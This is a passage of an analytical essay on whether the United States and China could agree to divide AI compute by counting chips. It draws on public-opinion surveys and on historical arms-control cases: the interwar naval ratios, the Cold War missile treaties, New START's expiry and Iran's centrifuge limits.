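Of the two aims, only dominance requires a country to be ahead of others. A president who has promised dominance can present a quota as a success if it is clearly larger than China's, but Beijing would find it hard to sign such an agreement. Self-reliance is easier to reconcile with a division of chips, unless the division depends on American permission. A Chinese leader could accept fewer chips than the United States has and still say that China relied on no one.

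Both governments have nonetheless been more flexible than these texts suggest. Washington has licensed numbered batches of chips for sale to China and taken a quarter of the price as a tariff, while Beijing has considered setting a number of its own. People find it offensive to trade a sacred value in this way, so neither government seems to treat AI as one. This evidence is limited because the United States sold an older generation of chips and kept better ones for itself, so it could still be pursuing dominance.

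Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* records that the two presidents also agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin talks between their governments on AI. Talk of a race did not stop them from meeting, but it may make any agreement harder to sign, since opponents in Congress could judge each clause of a treaty against the promise of dominance.

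### What Americans and Chinese people tell pollsters

Americans care less about leading in AI than their government does. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it mattered little or not at all. Among Republicans, 54 per cent considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. The same was true of 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

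A survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 seems to show stronger feelings. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 per cent rated American leadership at 10, and 72 per cent rated it at 6 or more. RAND concludes that the public sees AI as a contest that the country must win. That conclusion goes well beyond the answers, because people who rate something at 10 may still give up part of it for something else that they also rate at 10.

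Polls that ask about the trade-off, however, have found more support for safeguards than for keeping a lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that safeguards on AI were more popular than leading China in technology in a poll for a coalition of artists and other creative workers. The coalition campaigns for such safeguards, so its poll deserves less weight.

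In a University of Maryland survey, respondents considered arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies who used them could gain an advantage. Afterwards, 74 per cent supported the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Support barely differed between political parties. A ban is the simplest common ceiling because it sets every country's share at zero.

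Americans may find it easier to accept an equal limit because few of them think their country leads in AI. Only 12 per cent told Pew Research Center that the United States was ahead of China, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead. An equal limit would look like a gain to the 36 per cent. But they are mistaken, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, and opponents of a treaty would be quick to point this out.

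Many Americans would even let other countries help run the most advanced systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports another question from the spring 2025 survey, about who should manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who valued American leadership highly were more likely to choose an institution, including a multinational one. Those who worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or private companies instead.

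The question did not name the partnership's members, so an American who pictured Britain and Japan might answer differently if asked about a data centre that Chinese inspectors helped to guard. Sargent and colleagues found that worry about China did not depend on how familiar people were with AI. They think wider tensions between the United States and China may have to ease before Americans will accept governance by institutions outside their control.

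*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) allows a comparison with China. It reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference for international rules over national ones was only about a quarter as large.

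Respondents in China and the United States, the two countries that would have to make the main bargain, were the least interested in international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international regulation. Americans did strongly prefer safety to innovation. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference could have been due to chance. At least in the United States, a leader would therefore win more support for a treaty by presenting it as a safety measure than as an achievement in international cooperation.

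Another survey suggests that many Chinese people want parity. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that, of 2,506 adults surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 57 per cent expected a balanced trade agreement with the United States and only 5 per cent expected China to make great concessions. If a trade war broke out, 62 per cent wanted China to retaliate even at a cost to its own economy. When asked how China should respond to continued American limits on chip exports, 40 per cent chose restrictions on rare earths (metals used in electronics and weapons), 35 per cent chose investment in Chinese chips, 21 per cent chose buying through other countries, and 4 per cent chose negotiation.

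The last figure is weaker evidence against a treaty than it seems, because people could pick only one response and the question was about reacting to pressure, not about an offer from an equal. OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) reports a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, which found the public split on whether China should seek dominance in the world or share leadership. Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell a pollster, particularly where the government's position is well known.

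If the American public insisted on more than half of some total and the Chinese public on at least half, no division would satisfy both, however small the units. Using several measures might help more than using smaller units. If an agreement gave the United States more chips and China more electric power for data centres, each government could point to the measure on which its country came out ahead.

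### A stake without a long past

In the Japanese experiment, past ownership hardened opinion, but economic value did not. This is encouraging for agreements on AI, which is extremely valuable but which no earlier generation owned, and no one has grown up being taught that a certain number of chips belongs to their nation. The closest case in the experiment is the island that had belonged to no country, where over 40 per cent of respondents accepted joint sovereignty. Hassner found that people increasingly see a disputed territory as a single whole over time, which also suggests that an early agreement on AI would be easier than a late one.

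Feelings of ownership can develop quickly, though. American officials already describe Chinese distillation of American models as theft, which implies that the capability belonged to America. In China, limits on chips could come to stand for foreign attempts to hold the country back, as sanctions did in Iran. Even ordinary goods sold by weight can become sacred. Gandhi made salt a symbol of India's right to govern itself, and a larger salt ration would not have satisfied the people who marched with him.

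The dispute could also become tied to the older one over Taiwan. Factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Beijing claims the island on historical grounds. An agreement that counted Taiwan's output, or let inspectors into its factories, would have to specify whether the factories were under Taiwan's or China's authority. Negotiators might avoid the problem by counting chips where companies install them instead of where they are made.

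### An experiment on units

Advocates of metering assume that people who refuse to share leadership in AI might still agree to divide up chips. Researchers could test this by choosing one settlement, such as one that lets the United States and China each run 5 million advanced chips, and describing it in different ways to randomly chosen groups of Americans and Chinese.

| Group | Description of the settlement |
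|---|---|
| 1 | The two countries will be equals in AI, and neither will lead |
| 2 | Each country will run half of the two countries' advanced chips |
| 3 | Each country will run 5 million advanced chips |
| 4 | Each country will run 5 million advanced chips, so neither will lead in AI |

If more people accept the deal in group 3 than in group 1, the units have made a difference. Group 2 would show whether a fraction works as well as a count. Group 4 matters most, because people might accept a number of chips only because they don't realise what it means. If acceptance rises in group 3 and falls back in group 4, the unit has only hidden what is at stake, which a treaty's opponents would point out early in the debate.

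Each group would need about 1,500 people to give the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40 to 45 per cent. For an effect as big as that of past ownership in Japan, about 120 people per group would give the same chance. Before reading the description, respondents could answer a version of the question Dehghani and colleagues used, asking whether their country should ever give up the lead in AI. If 14 per cent held that lead sacred, a group of 1,500 would contain about 210 such people, and the researchers could check whether counting chips made them angrier.

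A second part could test whether the units are small enough by asking respondents for the smallest share they would accept for their own country. If the typical American answer were 55 per cent and the typical Chinese answer 42, only an American share from 55 to 58 per cent would satisfy both. Dividing the chips into tenths would then be too coarse, because the closest American shares would be 50 and 60 per cent. If the typical Chinese answer were 50, smaller units would not help, because the two minimums would add up to more than 100 per cent.

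Researchers could also vary the reason for the agreement, the strength of inspection, and whether the other side offered money or recognition. The inspection test should use a deal in which the respondent's own country gives something up, unlike the deal in the Japanese study. Constructivists would expect the minimum share respondents would accept to depend mostly on the reason and the recognition, while rationalists would expect inspection to matter more.

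Ordinary citizens may answer differently from the people who negotiate. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals cared less about putting safety before innovation than other respondents did, though the two groups did not differ over national and international rules. Researchers can interview leaders as well as the public, as *Reframing Sacred Values* did in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. But honest answers are harder to get from officials, because an official who expects the other government to read the results has an incentive to overstate the minimum share they would accept.

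## What happened when states counted arms

Surveys provide only limited evidence of how governments would behave under a quota for AI, but governments have already bargained over counted quantities of arms. Three especially useful cases are battleships between the world wars, American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and Iran's uranium programme. In all three, negotiators found units to count and signed agreements based on them, but none of the main agreements is still in force.

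### Battleships in fixed proportions

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that strained all three budgets. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping many of them and fixing the fleets' sizes roughly in proportion to their existing strength. France and Italy joined the resulting treaty in February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, H.M. Stationery Office, 1924).

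| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of US total | Number of ships at the maximum size | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 5 | 60,000 |

People called this the 5:5:3 ratio, after the shares of the three largest navies. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, or 367,500 tons. That was 52,500 tons more than the ratio allowed it, the weight of one and a half of the largest ships.

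This small amount mattered because Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender, according to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025). If Japan had 70 per cent of America's tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, too weak to attack with confidence. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as large. According to the historical encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the American navy had made much the same calculation, so the American delegation held out for the larger margin. Both navies believed that the odds of a Pacific war changed sharply somewhere between the two figures, as they do at the river in Fearon's example. Negotiators could have set a compromise figure precise to the ton, but it would still have fallen on one side of that point or the other.

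The United States, Britain and Japan settled the dispute by promising not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, obtained this clause as compensation for the lower ratio. It covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. American tonnage stayed the same but became less useful against Japan, because a fleet sent there would have had no strong base nearby.

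Hughes had listed the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship, for scrapping as unfinished. Japan, where schoolchildren had helped pay for the ship, insisted that it was complete. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States finished two ships that it would otherwise have scrapped and Britain built two new ones.

Kato had strong reasons to accept Japan's share rather than continue an arms race he expected to lose. He said that only the United States could lend Japan money and that Japan could not cope with further American naval expansion. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that the treaty also held down the American fleet, which made it less of a threat to Japan. Armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930.

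### Why the same powers did not limit aircraft

The naval treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it needed none, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and reporters could see them. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. The obstacle was that trained conscripts could return from civilian life at short notice and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. It was not a lack of divisibility, since soldiers and aeroplanes come in much smaller units than battleships. Inspectors could have monitored both the reservists and the factories, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had, the "bareness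 of the cupboard" as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

This comparison is good evidence that being able to count a rival's arms matters, since the governments and the period were the same. Being able to count arms is different from being able to divide them, however. An AI data centre is hard to hide, like a shipyard, but its chips can switch from civilian to military work even faster than an aircraft factory could. A treaty that counted chips would therefore have better precedents than one that tried to limit their military use.

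### Cruisers and the meaning of 60 per cent

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no total for cruisers. The large navies soon built cruisers up to the limits on tonnage and guns. Japan's navy put money into types of ship that the treaty didn't cover and into better ships of the types it did. Oh considers this a reasonable strategy for the weaker fleet.

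A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits and failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed. Cruiser tonnage was easy to measure, but the same tonnage was not worth the same to both countries. The British wanted many small cruisers to protect their trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones for long voyages in the Pacific.

In 1930 the powers agreed on limits for smaller warships at a conference in London. Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016), an extract from the memoir of a Japanese destroyer captain, gives Japan's limits as 62 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* gives 60 per cent for heavy cruisers and about 70 per cent for all these ships together. Japan therefore got almost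 exactly the overall share it wanted.

Japan's naval officers were still furious. Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff (not the Kato who had negotiated in Washington), tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty. The low figure for heavy cruisers, the most powerful ships under discussion, was part of the reason. But Kato Kanji also held that the real issue was national prestige and that a sovereign country had a right to an equal navy, which would make even 70 per cent a concession.

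Many other Japanese saw the ratio as an honour. Oh argues that the country's leaders in the 1920s accepted a smaller navy because the treaties placed Japan beside the Western powers and above the rest of Asia. A crowd at Tokyo station cheered the negotiators when they came home from London in June 1930. The Depression then discredited both the politicians who had defended the treaties and their economic policies. Extremists murdered a former finance minister and the prime minister in 1932, and over the next two years the navy forced out its moderate senior officers.

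In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for itself, Britain and the United States. Its ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had helped negotiate the ratios of 1930, also ruled out any agreement to build less than that maximum, calling such an agreement "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". Japan's share had, if anything, improved, but it had come to signify inferiority rather than great-power status.

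Equality also mattered militarily, because Britain and the United States had other oceans to guard and a Japanese fleet of equal size would have dominated the western Pacific. Matsudaira proposed that Washington recognise that area as Japan's. A rationalist could therefore read the talk of humiliation as cover for an ordinary bid for power. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed it as a smoke screen when Matsudaira blamed Japanese hostility to the ratio on the American immigration law of 1924, which had shut out Japanese immigrants.

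Scholars disagree about how much the insult mattered. The political scientists Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee argue that racial exclusion did much to turn Japan against the existing order. Oh replies that Japan stayed in the naval system after 1924 and signed another treaty in 1930. This timing is evidence against the idea that the insult was enough by itself. But it is compatible with the more modest claim that the hardliners already had their grievance and the Depression made more people willing to listen to it.

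Japan's delegates walked out of the last naval conference on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, hardly anyone in the West seemed troubled, because American and British leaders were convinced they would win an arms race. They saw no need to make concessions to get a deal.

The ratio also ranked the European powers. Britain had long had the strongest navy in the world, and the treaty made that position easier to give up by presenting the change as equality with the United States. France resented Italy's promotion to its own level, and neither country accepted the main limits of 1930.

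### From launchers to warheads

The United States proposed a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which froze the number of launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

Their model shows why better detection can have this effect. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a one-in-ten chance each year of completing a weapon that would leave it 40 better off than it would be without a deal. The attempt costs 1 a year, so cheating brings an expected gain of 4 − 1 = 3. If keeping the deal is worth 10, the state will comply as long as cheating carries at least a 30 per cent chance of losing it. Completing the weapon would reveal the cheating, which accounts for 10 of those 30 percentage points, so the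 rival must detect about 22 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts. Weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring. If the chance of success doubles to one in five, the gain from cheating rises to 7 and the rival must detect 62.5 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts.

The balance of missiles also changed between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1972 it had more. Better counting and rough equality both made a deal easier, and the two cases alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

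| Agreement | What it counted | Main limit | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | 1,054 on land for the United States, 1,618 for the Soviet Union | Warheads per missile, bombers |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Launchers and bombers | 2,400 each, later 2,250 | The total number of warheads |
| START I, 1991 | Warheads, by agreed rules | 6,000 each | Many bomber weapons, stored warheads |
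| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads | 1,550 each | Stored warheads, short-range weapons |

Because SALT I counted launchers, each side could put more warheads on a missile. The United States had begun doing this in 1970. By the mid-1970s it still had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman missiles, but 550 of them held missiles with three warheads each, so the force had grown from 1,000 warheads to 2,100. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles that could carry up to ten.

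This was at least partly deliberate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that states use arms control to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, and that the Nixon administration sought all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In that year's agreement on launchers, the United States limited something the Soviet Union was building faster and left unrestricted a technology in which the United States was ahead. This advantage lasted until the Soviet Union acquired the technology too.

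A limit on chips would leave developers free to improve their methods, in much the same way. The change to multiple warheads tripled the number of warheads one Minuteman launcher could deliver, and Tadepalli's central estimate is that better methods triple the useful work of a chip in about 14 months. Arms negotiators had time to change the unit they counted between treaties, but AI negotiators would need to include a way to revise the unit in the first treaty.

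Later agreements counted warheads, which was difficult for bombers because they are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons. Inspectors would often have found nothing to count, so New START counted every bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Both sides knew the figure was wrong, but they accepted it because they could apply it without arguing and neither thought the error dangerous enough to justify a more intrusive method.

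The 1987 INF treaty banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could lose track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. In the second round of talks, it devised a narrower scheme built around one production site and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals' objections hid incompetence more than they protected secrets. Because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, it is hard to know how much the sensor contributed. But without something like it, even two willing governments would have struggled to agree on inspections.

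### Equal totals for unequal forces

SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. American bombers and multiple warheads made up for the difference, but the unequal numbers were easier to explain on television than the reasons for them. Congress, led by Senator Henry Jackson, called for later treaties not to leave the United States with inferior forces, and from then on the main totals were equal.

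The forces under these totals remained very different. The Soviet Union kept more of its warheads on large land-based missiles, while the United States relied more on submarines and bombers. An equal total let each government tell its public that it was second to nobody and still build the forces that suited it. Moscow also gained formal recognition as Washington's equal, so parity solved the problem of status, at least between two countries.

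Parity works less well among three countries. President Donald Trump wants China in any new nuclear agreement. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so a treaty that preserved existing proportions would give it a lower ratio than Japan had in 1922. Equal totals would require deep American and Russian cuts or permit a large Chinese build-up. An analysis in War on the Rocks lists preserving parity and symmetry among the arms control assumptions that need rethinking. A two-party agreement on chips could copy the equal totals of the Cold War, but one that included Europe, India or the Gulf states would have to rank its members or find another way to distinguish them.

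### New START's expiry

New START ended in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Republic recounts that President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying the country could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's limits.

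In September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered the offer, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century (AP, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026). The United States wanted a "modernized" treaty instead (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Less than a week later, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026).

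No talks followed the expiry. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but woefully insufficient. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the meeting could be a starting point but that there was no reason to expect negotiations soon (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026).

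The two governments already had agreed definitions for counting, years of exchanged data and a limit that had applied to both. The old numbers were useful even without the treaty, because Moscow could offer in one sentence to observe them. But having those numbers did not make Washington want the offer. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides have to be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and that at present they do not seem to be.

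### Iran's centrifuges and its right to use them

Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

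Engineers can calculate how quickly a given number of centrifuges will turn a given stock of uranium into weapons material, so negotiators could allow more centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stock and keep the same warning time. They cannot make a similar trade with chips, because no one can calculate how many months a given number of chips would take to produce a dangerous AI system.

Iran was complying with the deal's limits when the United States withdrew in 2018, as the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes. The association favours such agreements, but international inspectors had also repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. American opponents objected mostly to the deal's expiry dates and to what it did not restrict, such as missiles and support for armed groups abroad.

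The deal also left a gap in research, because it restricted work on better centrifuges but let Iran test small numbers of them. Iran installed many more after the American withdrawal. If a new centrifuge enriches five times as fast as an old one, about 1,000 new ones can replace the 5,060 old ones that the deal allowed. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A new agreement could remove machines and material, but Iranian engineers would keep what they had learned.

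No number could settle whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium at all. After an interim agreement in 2013, Iran's president said the other powers had recognised that right, and the American secretary of state said they had not. The 2015 deal avoided the question by letting Iran run a limited number of centrifuges. Iranian leaders could point out that centrifuges were still running, and American leaders could point out how few there were.

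That ambiguity disappears if one side insists on zero. In April 2025 Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could enrich to 3.67 per cent, but a day later he said it must stop and eliminate its enrichment programme. No compromise exists between zero centrifuges and one, because any number above zero concedes the principle that Iran may enrich.

The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June and began a longer war on 28 February 2026, during negotiations. In June 2026, two months after a ceasefire, Iran's official news agency said that a final agreement would have to include the right to enrich uranium and keep the enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. American officials said that an interim memorandum called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to suspend sanctions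 without ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) reported that the memorandum left the rest of the nuclear dispute to two months of further talks.

Those two months passed without a settlement. By October the International Atomic Energy Agency had referred the matter to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Iran and the United States were still arguing over the terms for starting nuclear talks. Washington had accepted some of Iran's seven conditions, but a senior Iranian official called this inadequate, and both sides were threatening to escalate (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026)). Iran's security chief has since repeated that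 the enriched uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

Constructivists can point out that the bombing had already halted Iran's most sensitive enrichment, yet the quarrel over the right to enrich continued. The survey by Dehghani and colleagues found that some Iranians hold the programme sacred. But Iran has paused before without giving up the right. From late 2003 it suspended enrichment for about two years and called the step voluntary. Negotiators could use a pause again, agreeing on how long it would last and leaving the right out of the agreement.

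A rationalist can explain the deadlock without appealing to rights. Iran kept to one agreement that the United States abandoned, and the United States attacked during talks on another. A government with that experience would want to keep its uranium as insurance even if it cared nothing for principle. The United States has reason to fear that any permitted plant would keep Iran close to a bomb. Both explanations are probably partly right, and changing the number of centrifuges would not resolve either the dispute over rights or the mutual distrust.

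Counting Iran's stocks has also become harder. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that checking them would be slow after a long gap in monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests why access may be the hardest part. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996. The sites inspectors wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the office that had hidden the weapons also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to worry about what it might learn from inspections. Iranian leaders, whose country has been under attack, have similar reasons to worry.

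### Did counting produce the agreements?

Coe and Vaynman make the best case that counting arms made agreements easier. They argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating often reveal enough to help an attacker. States agree when they can count weapons from a distance, as with battleships and missile silos, or when they find a way to inspect without revealing much, as with the INF Treaty. The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their theory also fits Putin's stated reason for keeping American inspectors out in 2023.

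Like the failed talks on aircraft, this supports the case for counting but not the case for smaller units.

Sceptics think that treaties mostly record what governments were already willing to do. NIPP (2026) builds on the strategist Colin Gray's *House of Cards*, which argued that arms control must fail because the hostility that makes it desirable also makes it unobtainable. On this account, it is fanciful to expect a hostile government to limit weapons it considers essential to its aims. NIPP adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. Japan's finances in 1921 and the American silence in 2026 both fit the view that willingness comes before treaties.

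But even a willing government can fail to get an agreement. Kato Tomosaburo wanted a treaty before he reached Washington, but he still needed a tonnage limit that bound the Americans and a ban on new bases that he could show to his admirals. Rivals can also reach agreements while remaining hostile, as they did during the Cold War. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control between adversaries (summarised in New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*"). If so, it helps to have the units and inspection methods ready, because the opportunity may be brief.

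A number can settle a quarrel over rank or provoke one. Such rivalry existed without treaties. In 1889 Britain claimed a rank for itself by adopting the rule that its navy should match the next two combined, and no other country had agreed to it. Japan's own government, however, signed the Washington treaty's ranking, so Japanese opponents of the treaty could blame that government for the country's place.

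Setting the same limit for every country avoids publishing a ranking, and some proposals for AI do this. Japan asked for an equal limit on navies in 1934, but the two leading naval powers refused because they would have had to give up more than Japan. The United States would also give up more than China under an equal limit on AI. But it could still accept one for fear of losing control of AI, a fear nobody had about battleships in 1934.
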